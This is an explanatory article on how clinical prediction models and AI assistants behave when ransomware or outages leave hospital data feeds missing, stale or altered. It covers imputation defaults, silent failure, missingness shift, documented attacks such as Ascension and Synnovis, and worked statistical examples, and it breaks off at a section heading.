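# How clinical AI should behave when its data feeds are compromised or missing

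## Clinical AI, its data feeds and what ransomware does to them

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to support decisions about care. In hospitals it includes prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of conditions such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and language-model assistants, which read the patient's record and then answer questions, write summaries or take actions. Clinical AI depends on data feeds, the streams of records, results and measurements it reads from other hospital systems. Most of its inputs come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main computer record of its patients.

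Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In a hospital, it can cut or delay data feeds, or leave staff unsure whether the data are still correct. In October 2026, a ransomware attack forced the University of New Mexico's hospitals to divert ambulances, as Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*.

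A prediction model may keep displaying a score after it loses a data feed. If the missing data would have raised the score, the score will be too low. A clinician may find that reassuring, because a low score looks the same on the screen whether the patient is well or the laboratory link is down.

Some products are designed to fill in missing data. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes the VitalCare–Major Adverse Event Score, a commercial early warning score for patients on general wards. It requires the patient's age and five vital signs, and uses 13 other values when available. If one of those 13 is missing, the software carries forward the last known value, or substitutes a normal one if there is no earlier value. A table published with Sim's *Validation of a deep-learning-based early-warning system* lists the substitutes for the same 13 inputs, including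 a lactate of 0.7 and a white cell count of 7, both of which are healthy values.

The reasoning in *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* is that doctors usually skip a test because they suspect nothing wrong. This is a sensible guess in ordinary operation, and Sim and colleagues found that it worked better than two other ways of filling the gaps. But it is not always safe, even in ordinary operation. In *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets of vital signs from surgical patients and found that incomplete sets were about twice as likely as complete ones to contain a value that should have triggered an alert (15.1% against 7.6%). The reasoning fails during an outage, because a lactate result can be missing even though the doctor ordered it urgently and the laboratory measured it.

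This kind of fault is usually called silent failure, meaning that the system is wrong but looks normal to its users. *Loud or Silent?* (2026), a framework for testing models that combine several types of input, defines it more precisely. A model fails loudly when its output signals doubt that a monitor can catch, and silently when its output is wrong but far from the decision boundary, so nothing flags it. Alerts that never fire are especially hard to notice, and *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that defects that suppress alerts can go undetected for long periods.

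### From the analyser to the screen

When doctors suspect sepsis, they measure lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen. A lactate result passes through six steps before it affects a score on a screen, and any of those steps can fail.

1. A nurse draws the blood and sends it to the laboratory, in many hospitals through a pneumatic tube. This step can fail before any data exist: *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* includes reports of tube failures that held up specimens.

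2. The analyser measures the lactate and sends the number to the laboratory information system, the laboratory's own database. If this link fails, staff have to type the result in, and typing adds mistakes. Even in normal operation, according to a study cited in *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, transcription accounted for 2.6% of laboratory errors.

3. Software or staff compare the result with the normal range and with the patient's earlier results, then release it. When the laboratory system is down the analyser may still work. *Management of post-analytical processes in the clinical laboratory according to ISO 15189:2012* recommends printing results straight from the analyser in that case and entering them later. The doctor then has the lactate on paper and the model has nothing.

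4. An interface sends the released result to the EHR, usually as an HL7 message. HL7 (Health Level Seven) is a family of standards for exchanging health data, and its Version 2 sends each event, such as a new result, as a text message with a set place for each item.

5. A program extracts the result from the EHR and converts it into the form the model needs. Some programs do this through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a newer HL7 standard with which software can request individual items, such as a patient's latest lactate, over a web connection. The query can fail, or it can run correctly and look in a place that no longer holds the data.

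6. The model computes a score and sends it to the clinician's screen. At Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, the screen shows a colour-coded number that the software updates every 15 minutes, according to Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Replacing Rothman for Early Detection of At-Risk Patients*. The system in *DEPLOYR* (2023), built at Stanford, can write the score into the chart beside the vital signs.

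The interface in the fourth step can also damage a result while delivering it. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* (Luu, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) followed nine tests for a simulated patient between hospitals in Nebraska and Texas. For D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, typical readings of one reference specimen on the two hospitals' analysers were 278.7 and 0.368. Most of that difference comes from the units (nanograms against micrograms), but a program that ignored the unit would treat the readings as about 750-fold apart. Both hospitals used the same identifying code for the test. One hospital was also using two versions of HL7 Version 2 at once, and the versions differ in which fields a sender may leave empty.

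*"Meaningful use" of electronic health records* explains that US rules make the laboratory responsible for results reaching their final destination accurately and on time. Luu and colleagues add that this destination is typically the first system downstream, such as the EHR. On that reading, the rules don't cover the onward transfer of results to a prediction model.

That step can be complicated. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a system that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. It fetches new data from the EHR every minute and recomputes its scores every five. Its circulatory model derives almost 600 statistics from 25 clinical variables, so one lost variable can disturb many inputs. In *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024), Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues report that they found around ten variables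 for blood pressure alone when they deployed a model. They warn that a connection can be lost when a source breaks down or when someone changes how the hospital records an item.

A model also depends on feeds that carry no measurements, such as the admission, discharge and transfer feed, which lists who is in the hospital. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes an infection-risk model that ran on live data at the University of Michigan for 356 days and produced no scores on 10 of them because of a fault in that feed. A missing score is at least visible, but a new score calculated from old data is harder to spot, because the time on the screen is normally when the score was calculated, and the lactate result behind it may be from the day before.

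### Missing, stale and tampered data, and dataset shift

Missing data are values that the model expects and does not receive. Stale data are values that were once correct but are now too old for the decision at hand. The age limit depends on the item, since a blood group from last year is still good but a lactate from yesterday may be worthless. Tampered data are values that someone has deliberately altered. Software can count missing values, and it can check the age of a value if the measurement time is still attached. These checks may not detect a well-made alteration, which can leave no gap and carry a plausible time.

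Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives, and it can occur without an attack. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) tested replicas of two commercial sepsis models on intensive-care records spanning several years. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC of the replicas built on one vendor's list of inputs fell by 0.08 to 0.20. A major cause was a change of diagnosis codes in 2015, when every feed was presumably working. Because these were replicas, the drop may be a different size in the commercial products.

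Infrastructure shift is the part of dataset shift that comes from how data are extracted and delivered, as opposed to changes in patients or care. Ötles and colleagues found a neat way to isolate it. They scored the same 26,864 hospital stays twice, first on the live data and afterwards on data for the same period from the hospital's research database. The AUC was 0.767 live and 0.783 on the research data. The year before, on research data, it had been 0.778. The total drop therefore splits in two:

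0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The first term, the effect of a year's change in patients and care, slightly improved performance. The second, infrastructure shift, accounts for the whole loss, which is small and not statistically significant. But the average hides some large individual errors. In 46 stays the live and research scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the live pipeline had failed. An outage can make a few patients' scores badly wrong while barely changing the figure that a hospital would normally monitor.

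### How an attack unfolds

An attack typically begins with an intrusion, often when a user opens a malicious link or attachment (Sittig and Singh, 2016, *A Socio-Technical Approach to Preventing, Mitigating, and Recovering from Ransomware Attacks*). The intruders may then wait. PwC's review for Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) of the 2021 attack on its systems dates the first infection to 18 March and the encryption to 14 May, eight weeks later. The feeds run normally during this time, but intruders who gain administrator rights, as the HSE's attackers did by 7 May, may be able to change records as well as read them, so tampering could go unnoticed.

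The criminals often steal patients' records next, because threatening to publish them is a second way to extract payment. This may be the worst stage for patients' privacy, but it does not affect the model's inputs, because copying a file does not alter it.

Ransomware spreads from machine to machine, so the laboratory's server may fail while the one that stores vital signs keeps working. A model then receives only some of its inputs, which is the condition most likely to produce a believable wrong score. At this stage, no one knows there is an attack. In Ireland, the encryption began at 01:00, and the first reports from hospitals reached the HSE at 02:50. A model that recomputes every five minutes would have produced 22 rounds of scores in between.

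The hospital itself usually causes the next and larger loss by shutting down systems to contain the attack. Sittig and Singh advise disconnecting infected computers and, if the attack is widespread, shutting down the whole network. The HSE switched off all its systems. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a US hospital network that did much the same in October 2020, during an attack that eventually encrypted more than 1,300 servers. A shutdown cuts off healthy machines along with infected ones. PwC found no evidence that the Irish attackers had compromised medical devices directly, but data still stopped flowing into and out of them. For clinical AI, a deliberate shutdown is better than encryption in one respect, because staff know when it happened and what it covers. A model on the hospital's own servers, like BEACON, would probably stop running too, but one that a vendor hosts elsewhere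 might keep displaying scores from the last data it received.

Restoration is slow and gradual. The hospital in *When all computers shut down* built a new network, gave all its equipment new network addresses, reinstalled its software from scratch and approved each restored database before anyone could use it. The HSE had about half of its applications back after a month and 99% after four. The first data to return may be old. According to *A resilient workforce*, Irish backup systems held only basic patient data from the previous 7 to 15 days, which soon lost relevance. Meanwhile, staff do the back-entry, typing the paper records from the outage into the computer. Some Irish patients had received temporary record numbers, which staff then had to match to the old ones. If a model is reconnected at this point, a single patient's data can have missing values, stale values and results filed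 under the wrong number.

### A teaching model

The effect of each fault is easiest to follow in a model small enough to work out by hand. The one below estimates the chance of sepsis from four yes-or-no conditions. The model and its numbers are invented for teaching.

| Condition | Added to the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above 110 beats per minute | 1.0 | × 2.7 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 mmHg | 1.0 | × 2.7 |
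| Lactate above 2 mmol/L | 1.2 | × 3.3 |
| White cell count above 12 thousand per microlitre | 0.8 | × 2.2 |

The log-odds start at −4, and each condition that the patient meets adds its amount. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 50% means odds of 1 and a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Models use them because separate pieces of evidence can then simply be added, and the result always converts back to a risk between 0 and 100%:

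risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A patient who meets none of the conditions has log-odds of −4, a risk of 1.8%. The model alerts when the risk is above 30%, or log-odds of about −0.85.

The example patient meets all four conditions. The sum is −4 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, the risk is 50%, and the alert fires. The sum is 0.85 above the threshold, which is less than the 1.2 that lactate contributes.

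Real models of this type are much larger. The one that Ötles and colleagues tested is also a logistic regression (a model that adds up log-odds), but it has 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. The same design choice arises at either size. The program must evaluate "is lactate above 2?" even when no lactate result has arrived, and a substitute value of 0.7 produces a "no", just as a measured 0.7 would.

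## What happened in documented hospital outages

In the teaching model, one lactate result can decide whether an alert fires. It is harder to show that missing results like this harm real patients, because an attack usually disables many systems at once. Studies of billing and admission records cover many hospitals but measure only the combined effect. Investigations and staff accounts of single outages give more detail about what went wrong, though their evidence is often weaker.

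### Deaths and admissions at attacked hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*.

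The study compared 148 attacked hospitals with 873 similar ones in the same states but in different hospital regions, where diverted patients were unlikely to end up. A simple before-and-after comparison of death rates would be misleading. Patients still in hospital on any given date tend to be sicker than those whose stays have recently ended, because the short, easy stays are already over.

At the control hospitals, which were not attacked, patients present on the attack date had a death rate 2.8 percentage points higher than patients whose stays had ended in the five weeks before. This gap was 1.2 points wider at the attacked hospitals, and that difference is the estimated effect of the attack. The estimate is 1.27 points after adjustment for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients. This is an increase of about 34% relative to the average death rate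 of 3.74%.

The 38% estimate comes from a second control group, hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. Attacked hospitals are larger than the matched hospitals and already had a higher death rate in 2019 (3.1% against 2.7%), so hospitals attacked later should be a closer comparison. The estimate barely changed when they were used instead.

The direction of the effect looks fairly solid, but its size is uncertain. The standard error that Neprash and colleagues report gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate, which means between about 10% and more than 50% more deaths. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate is 1.15 points and only marginally significant. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, put the first estimate at 0.77 points, so the choice of method clearly matters. The draft also found no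 increase in 30-day mortality. This could be because some of the patients would have died within a few weeks anyway, or because the 30-day figure is too noisy to show the effect.

The study estimated 69 to 76 extra deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*.

Medicare claims can't show whether lost decision support caused any of this increase, because they don't record which systems failed or whether the hospital used a prediction model. An attack can disable the EHR, the laboratory link, imaging, drug dispensing and the telephones together. In the draft, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, while the number of clinicians providing care changed no differently than at the control hospitals, which suggests that the staff were there but had fewer tools. The average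 also includes some mild attacks. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of attacks on hospitals affected patient care in some way, so about a quarter did not.

The WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world on 12 May 2017, infected 34 of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected and uninfected trusts over the following week. Infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. The study found no difference in deaths in accident and emergency departments.

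This is weak evidence that the attack was harmless. The average trust had only 0.3 such deaths a day, and the confidence interval ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more, so the data could not rule out an increase of around a third, about the size of the American estimate. The study also left out deaths on the wards, where the American researchers found their effect. And the attack was short, because a researcher found a way to stop its spread on the first evening.

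*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found a higher mortality index in 2017 at trusts that WannaCry affected. But that index covers a whole year, and a disruption of about a week seems unlikely to change it much. Trusts with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised mortality.

### Diverted patients and the hospitals next door

A ransomware attack also affects hospitals whose own computers are working. On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a San Diego health system with four hospitals and about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. Michigan Public (2023) identified the system as Scripps from the attack's date and location. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments at a neighbouring health system that the ransomware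 had not infected. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, then counted cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

| Neighbouring hospitals | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
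| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests | 21 | 38 | 19 |
| Survived an arrest outside hospital with good brain function | 4 of 10 | 1 of 22 | 5 of 12 |

The alarming result in the last row is based on very few patients. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer ambulance journeys or crowded departments could explain it, but they lacked the transport times to check. Some care held up well. Stroke patients waited a median of 18 minutes for a brain scan during the attack, compared with 19 before it.

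During the attack, confirmed strokes rose from 3.6 to 6.7 per thousand emergency visits, so an arriving patient was almost twice as likely to be having one. This change in patient mix is the important one for clinical AI, because a model's risk estimates depend on how common a condition was in the data used to build it. If the condition becomes more common, the estimates will be too low, even when every input is correct and on time.

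The teaching model shows the size of the error. Suppose the odds of sepsis double among arriving patients, but the disease looks the same as before. The odds then double for every patient with a given set of findings, and the starting log-odds should rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. Without that correction, a patient with a fast heart rate, a high lactate and a high white cell count, but normal blood pressure, still gets −4 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1.0. The model calculates a risk of 27% and doesn't alert, although the correct risk is 42%, well above the 30% threshold.

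The doubling is an assumption, since neither San Diego study measured sepsis or tested a model. But the example points to a problem for monitoring. The patients' average age was 49.6 before the attack and 49.8 during it, and the shares of women and of ethnic groups hardly changed, so a monitor that tracked only these characteristics would have detected nothing unusual.

At the attacked hospital itself, a model that kept running may instead overestimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and sepsis, at least until ambulance arrivals recovered. In the draft by McGlave and colleagues, the share of inpatients with one of these conditions fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about an eighth, in the first week. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26%.

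San Diego was probably a severe case. Nationally, Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began, and the earlier draft also reported none among those admitted in the first week. Most attacks presumably divert fewer patients than the one in San Diego, which disabled a quarter of the region's hospital care for a month.

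### Lost results and weeks on paper

A cyberattack on Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 American hospitals, began on 8 May 2024 and locked staff out of the EHR, some telephones, and systems for ordering tests and drugs. Ascension announced on 14 June, more than five weeks later, that it had restored the EHR everywhere. Clinicians in three states described what those weeks were like in WUWF's *Cyberattack led to harrowing lapses at Ascension hospitals, clinicians say*.

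Staff worked with handwritten notes, faxes, sticky notes and spreadsheets. Laboratory results came late or disappeared. A nurse in Michigan said that a woman with low blood sugar had a cardiac arrest and died after staff waited four hours for results that never arrived. In Kansas, an intensive care nurse could not use the computer scan that normally checks that a drug matches the patient, and nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug. A doctor in Detroit described a patient who needed a ventilator after receiving someone else's narcotic because of a paperwork mix-up.

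Privacy law prevented the reporters from checking these accounts against medical records, and Ascension declined to answer questions about them. The accounts show what staff say happened, but not how often, or whether the patients would have done better with working computers. They are consistent with one another, however, and one explains why returning to paper did not restore the old way of working. The Kansas nurse, who had used paper charts for about half of her career, said hospitals used to have systems for getting paper orders to other departments quickly, but those systems no longer exist. A pharmacy manager at another health system said most emergency plans he had seen covered outages of one to three days.

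Some data remained unavailable after the outage ended. Ascension warned that records from the downtime "may be temporarily inaccessible" while it updated its patient portal. If the clinical record had the same gap, a model that restarted on 14 June could have treated a patient's early May results as the latest. It would also have missed any diagnosis made or drug started while staff were working on paper.

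Working on paper can also introduce mistakes that look like ordinary data. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites laboratory staff who saw more specimens with wrong names and case numbers during an attack. If nobody catches such a mistake, a correct measurement ends up in the wrong patient's record, and a check for missing values will not detect the error.

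A second attack in 2024 came closer to removing a single feed. On 3 June, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025), the hospital trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait, caused by the attack, for a blood test result. The BBC also reported nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one case and moderate harm in 14.

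This case is stronger evidence than the Ascension accounts because investigators reviewed the patient's care. It also most closely matches the danger that the teaching model illustrates. The attackers hit the laboratory company, so vital signs recorded at a hospital could still have reached a prediction model while blood results arrived hours late. The BBC report does not mention any such model.

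### The Springhill case

*Cyberattack on Alabama hospital linked to 1st alleged ransomware death*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, shut down its network for nearly eight days in July 2019 because of ransomware. A baby girl born there on 17 July had severe brain damage and died the following year. Her mother's lawsuit against the hospital claimed that the failure of electronic devices had kept a doctor from monitoring the baby properly during delivery, AP (2021) reported.

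The fetal monitor seems to have worked. According to HIPAA Journal, the lawsuit alleges that the only record of the baby's heart rate was on paper at the bedside and that staff could not see it at the nurses' station. A large screen there normally shows the tracings, so several people can notice a problem. Schneier on Security's *A Death Due to Ransomware* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on text messages that the obstetrician sent to the nurse manager. She wrote "This was preventable" in one message, and in another that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readout.

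The messages are evidence of what the obstetrician believed afterwards, but they don't settle who was at fault or whether an earlier delivery would have saved the child. AP's *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital* reported that the hospital argued any blame lay with the obstetrician, who knew about the attack, and that she denied doing anything that harmed the baby. The two sides later settled, but the hospital was reportedly refusing to pay in May 2024 (Gooding, 2024, *Mobile, Alabama Hospital Refuses to Pay Settlement in Landmark Ransomware Death Lawsuit*). None of these accounts describes a court ruling on the cause of death, so it is wrong to cite Springhill as a proven death from ransomware, although people often do.

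If the allegation is right, the measurement existed but the person who needed it never saw it, though staff had a chance to notice that the screen was not working. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* quotes an anonymous Reddit post describing what would be a silent failure, which is harder to notice. In that account, a monitor was picking up the mother's heart rate, staff mistook it for the baby's, and the baby was born without brain activity. The post is not reliable evidence that this happened.

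### The CrowdStrike outage

Hospitals can lose their data feeds without being attacked. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that disruption was detected at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The data came from an existing system for spotting ransomware attacks, which regularly checked whether hospitals' internet services responded.

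The researchers identified 1,098 disrupted services and tried to work out what each was for. At least 239 related directly to patient care, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and portals where staff read patient records. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

The study included requests to hospitals' FHIR endpoints (the web addresses for data requests). Immediately after the update, the endpoints of 52 health organisations, which together run 299 hospitals, did not respond. The median interruption was 5.1 hours. A clinical AI model that requests new data every five minutes would have about 61 failed requests in a row in that time.

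The study counted 128 endpoint interruptions on the day of the outage and an average of six a day in the two weeks before it. So a hospital that connects a model to such an endpoint should expect some interruptions in ordinary operation. Before any attack, it can use them to learn how the model behaves when the endpoint fails.

These measurements come from outside the hospitals, which limits what they can prove. An endpoint may stop responding to the internet while doctors inside can still open the record, and an internal link may fail without any outside sign. The study also did not measure harm to patients. Unlike in a ransomware attack, nobody had broken in, so once the computers restarted, staff had no particular reason to suspect that someone had altered the data. That suspicion is one reason recovery from an attack can take weeks instead of hours.

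### No published account of deployed AI during an attack

Attacks have continued in 2026, including at the University of New Mexico's hospitals. Many hospitals now run prediction models, and some must have had one in use when an attack began. Yet no published report appears to describe how a deployed AI model behaved during a ransomware attack, such as whether it stopped, kept showing old scores, or calculated new ones from incomplete data.

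The broadest source is *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review from September 2026. It lists 316 harms to patients, drawn from 59 studies across 13 countries and 184 Reddit posts. The systems that failed include patient records, paging, anaesthetic machines, blood fridges and door locks. The review describes no case involving a prediction model or a language-model assistant. The closest it comes is a warning about intensive care, where staff often rely on computers to calculate doses and interpret trends.

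The lack of reports about the models is not evidence that they behaved well. Hospitals typically collect reports of harm through the same computer systems that an attack disables, and some staff said on Reddit that they had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. The review also included only peer-reviewed studies in English, so it would have missed a hospital's internal investigation. Silent failures are especially unlikely to be reported, because someone has to notice them first. For now, the best evidence on how models respond to damaged feeds comes from faults in ordinary operation, like the ten days without scores at the University of Michigan, and from experiments in which researchers deliberately remove or alter the data.

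## When data are missing

A lactate result can be missing from a prediction model's inputs for three reasons:

- Nobody ordered the test, usually because nobody suspected a serious infection.
- A doctor ordered the test and the result is pending.
- The laboratory has the result, but it has not reached the model.

How staff should respond depends on why a lactate result is missing. If no test was ordered, there is no result to chase. If the result isn't ready, they may have to wait. If it is ready but hasn't reached the AI, they can phone the laboratory and have the number within minutes. The patients differ too, because a doctor was worried enough to order a lactate in the last two cases but not in the first.

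A model that reads only results receives the same empty field whatever the reason a result is missing. If it also reads orders, it can identify tests that nobody ordered. Timestamps help distinguish the other cases. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, advise evaluators to record separately when staff collected a specimen, when the laboratory produced the result and when clinicians could see it. If a nurse drew the blood three hours ago and there is still no lactate result, something has probably gone wrong. But this works only while staff order tests on the computer. During downtime they order on paper, so the model cannot distinguish an urgent lactate from a test that nobody ordered.

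Some records also store missing data as a "no". *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes an American healthcare provider whose records showed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public health data put the true figure for the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a mass vaccination site, and nobody had told the provider.

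### Informative missingness

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, which go back to work by Donald Rubin in 1976.

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when someone drops a tube.
- Data are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the record does contain. An example is a ward where doctors order lactate according to blood pressure alone. The name is confusing, since such gaps are not random in the everyday sense.
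- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on something outside the record, such as the missing value itself. A doctor may order a lactate because a patient looks grey and clammy. The patients without a lactate will then tend to have lower levels, even compared with others who have the same blood pressure.

Prediction raises a slightly different issue, which is whether the gap itself helps to predict the outcome. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, compare two probabilities:

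P(outcome | recorded values)

P(outcome | recorded values, and which values are missing)

If the fact that a value is missing is informative about the outcome, a model can become more accurate by using it. The older classes of missing data, such as "missing at random", don't identify when this is the case, because statisticians devised them for estimating relationships between variables. Data can be missing at random while their absence still helps predict the outcome.

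Many gaps in hospital data carry information about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, an order for the test was associated with three-year survival. Patients who had the test had higher odds of death for 211 of these and lower odds for 22, some of which doctors typically order at routine check-ups. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for people who seem well, and patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with a high count at 4 pm.

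The same data show how reassuring a gap normally is. About 94.3% of patients with a normal white cell count survived. The published totals imply a rate of about 96% for patients who had no count at all, so having no test was a better sign than having a normal result. (These figures do not adjust for age, and the patients with a count were about four years older than the average for the whole group.)

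Some models may depend heavily on such traces of clinical judgement. Yang and colleagues discuss a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of EHR software. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment. The exclusion also changes which patients and hours are counted, so the loss of these traces may not explain the whole drop. In a similar test, the AUC of an updated version fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

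A missing value can also suggest that a patient is in worse condition. Catoire and colleagues examined 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, of whom 147 had severe injuries. The record of whether the patient was short of oxygen was missing for 48 of the severely injured patients (32.7%), but for only 73 of the other 531 (13.7%). Whether a missing value suggests a sicker or a healthier patient depends on why staff leave the field empty.

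### How an outage changes the meaning of a gap

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order a lactate for 40 of them and for 190 of the other 950. The numbers are invented, but doctors do usually order the test more often for patients with sepsis. Normally, 770 patients have no lactate on record, and only 10 of them have sepsis. If the laboratory link fails, the patients whose results go missing join that group.

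| State of the laboratory feed | Patients with no lactate on record | Of these, patients with sepsis | P(sepsis given lactate missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Half of the results lost | 885 | 30 | 3.4% |
| All results lost | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

In a complete outage every patient has a gap, so a gap contains no information and a patient who has one is at the average risk of 5%. But a model built in normal times still treats the gap as evidence of a 1.3% risk. The error is worst for the 230 patients whose lactate the laboratory did measure. Of these, 40 have sepsis, a risk of 17%, but the model gives all 230 the same 1.3% risk as patients nobody was worried about.

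A complete outage is statistically the simplest case because the data are missing completely at random. If the link to one ward fails, the data are missing at random, because the record shows which ward each patient is on. The harm comes from the mismatch between the incomplete data and the data developers used to build the model.

Missingness indicators make this mismatch explicit. An indicator is an extra yes-or-no input, such as "lactate missing", for which the model learns a weight. In the example, the odds of sepsis are 50/950 overall and 10/760 among patients without a lactate, a quarter of the overall odds. A model with no other inputs would therefore learn to set the log-odds ln 4, or about 1.39, below the overall value whenever lactate is missing. This is correct in normal operation, but in an outage the model does the same for every patient, including the sickest.

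The patient in the teaching model, whose vital signs and blood results were all abnormal, had a risk of 50%. If the laboratory feed fails and the software substitutes normal values for both blood results, the sum becomes

−4 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 = −2

With the white cell count and lactate both missing, the risk is 12% and no alert fires. Losing only the white cell count would leave the risk at 31%, just above the threshold, while losing only the lactate would lower it to 23%. If the model had learned that patients with no blood tests do slightly better than patients with normal results, as in the Boston data, an indicator might subtract another 0.5 from the score, lowering the risk from 12% to 8%.

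The Bordeaux data illustrate the opposite error. Of the 121 patients with no oxygen record, 48 (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 22% of all patients. If a fault deleted that field for everyone, a model that had learned to associate a missing oxygen record with severe injury would overestimate the risk and raise false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues call this kind of change missingness shift, where the patients stay the same but the process that creates the gaps changes. They proved that a linear model that was the best possible on its original data can then do worse, by any margin, than guessing the average for everyone. In one of their constructed examples, two inputs normally offset each other and one disappears completely, much like a lost feed.

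A clinical version might involve D, the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and B, how far the pressure is below normal. Both point to a sicker patient, but more of the drug means less of a shortfall. With invented weights, and with D and the random terms e₁ and e₂ all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

severity = 3D + B + e₁

B = −3D + e₂

Substituting the second line into the first gives severity = e₁ + e₂, so guessing the average for every patient has a mean squared error of 2. If the drug feed fails and the software sets D to its average of zero, the model predicts B alone. Its error is then 3D + e₁, and the mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, five times that of guessing the average. A patient on a large dose has a normal-looking blood pressure, and the model no longer receives the dose that explains it.

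Zhou and colleagues also show, more reassuringly, that if the model has missingness indicators, the correct prediction for a given set of inputs and gaps stays the same after the shift. But the proof assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the patient or depend only on inputs the model always receives. It doesn't cover cases where a doctor orders a lactate because the patient looks ill, so the result offers little protection here.

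*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the pattern of tests and gaps as well as survival. On intensive-care records, the network handled changes in testing better than models that ignored the pattern. It was designed for differences in testing between hospitals, regions and countries, which are probably milder than a laboratory sending no results at all.

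### Ways of handling a gap at the moment of use

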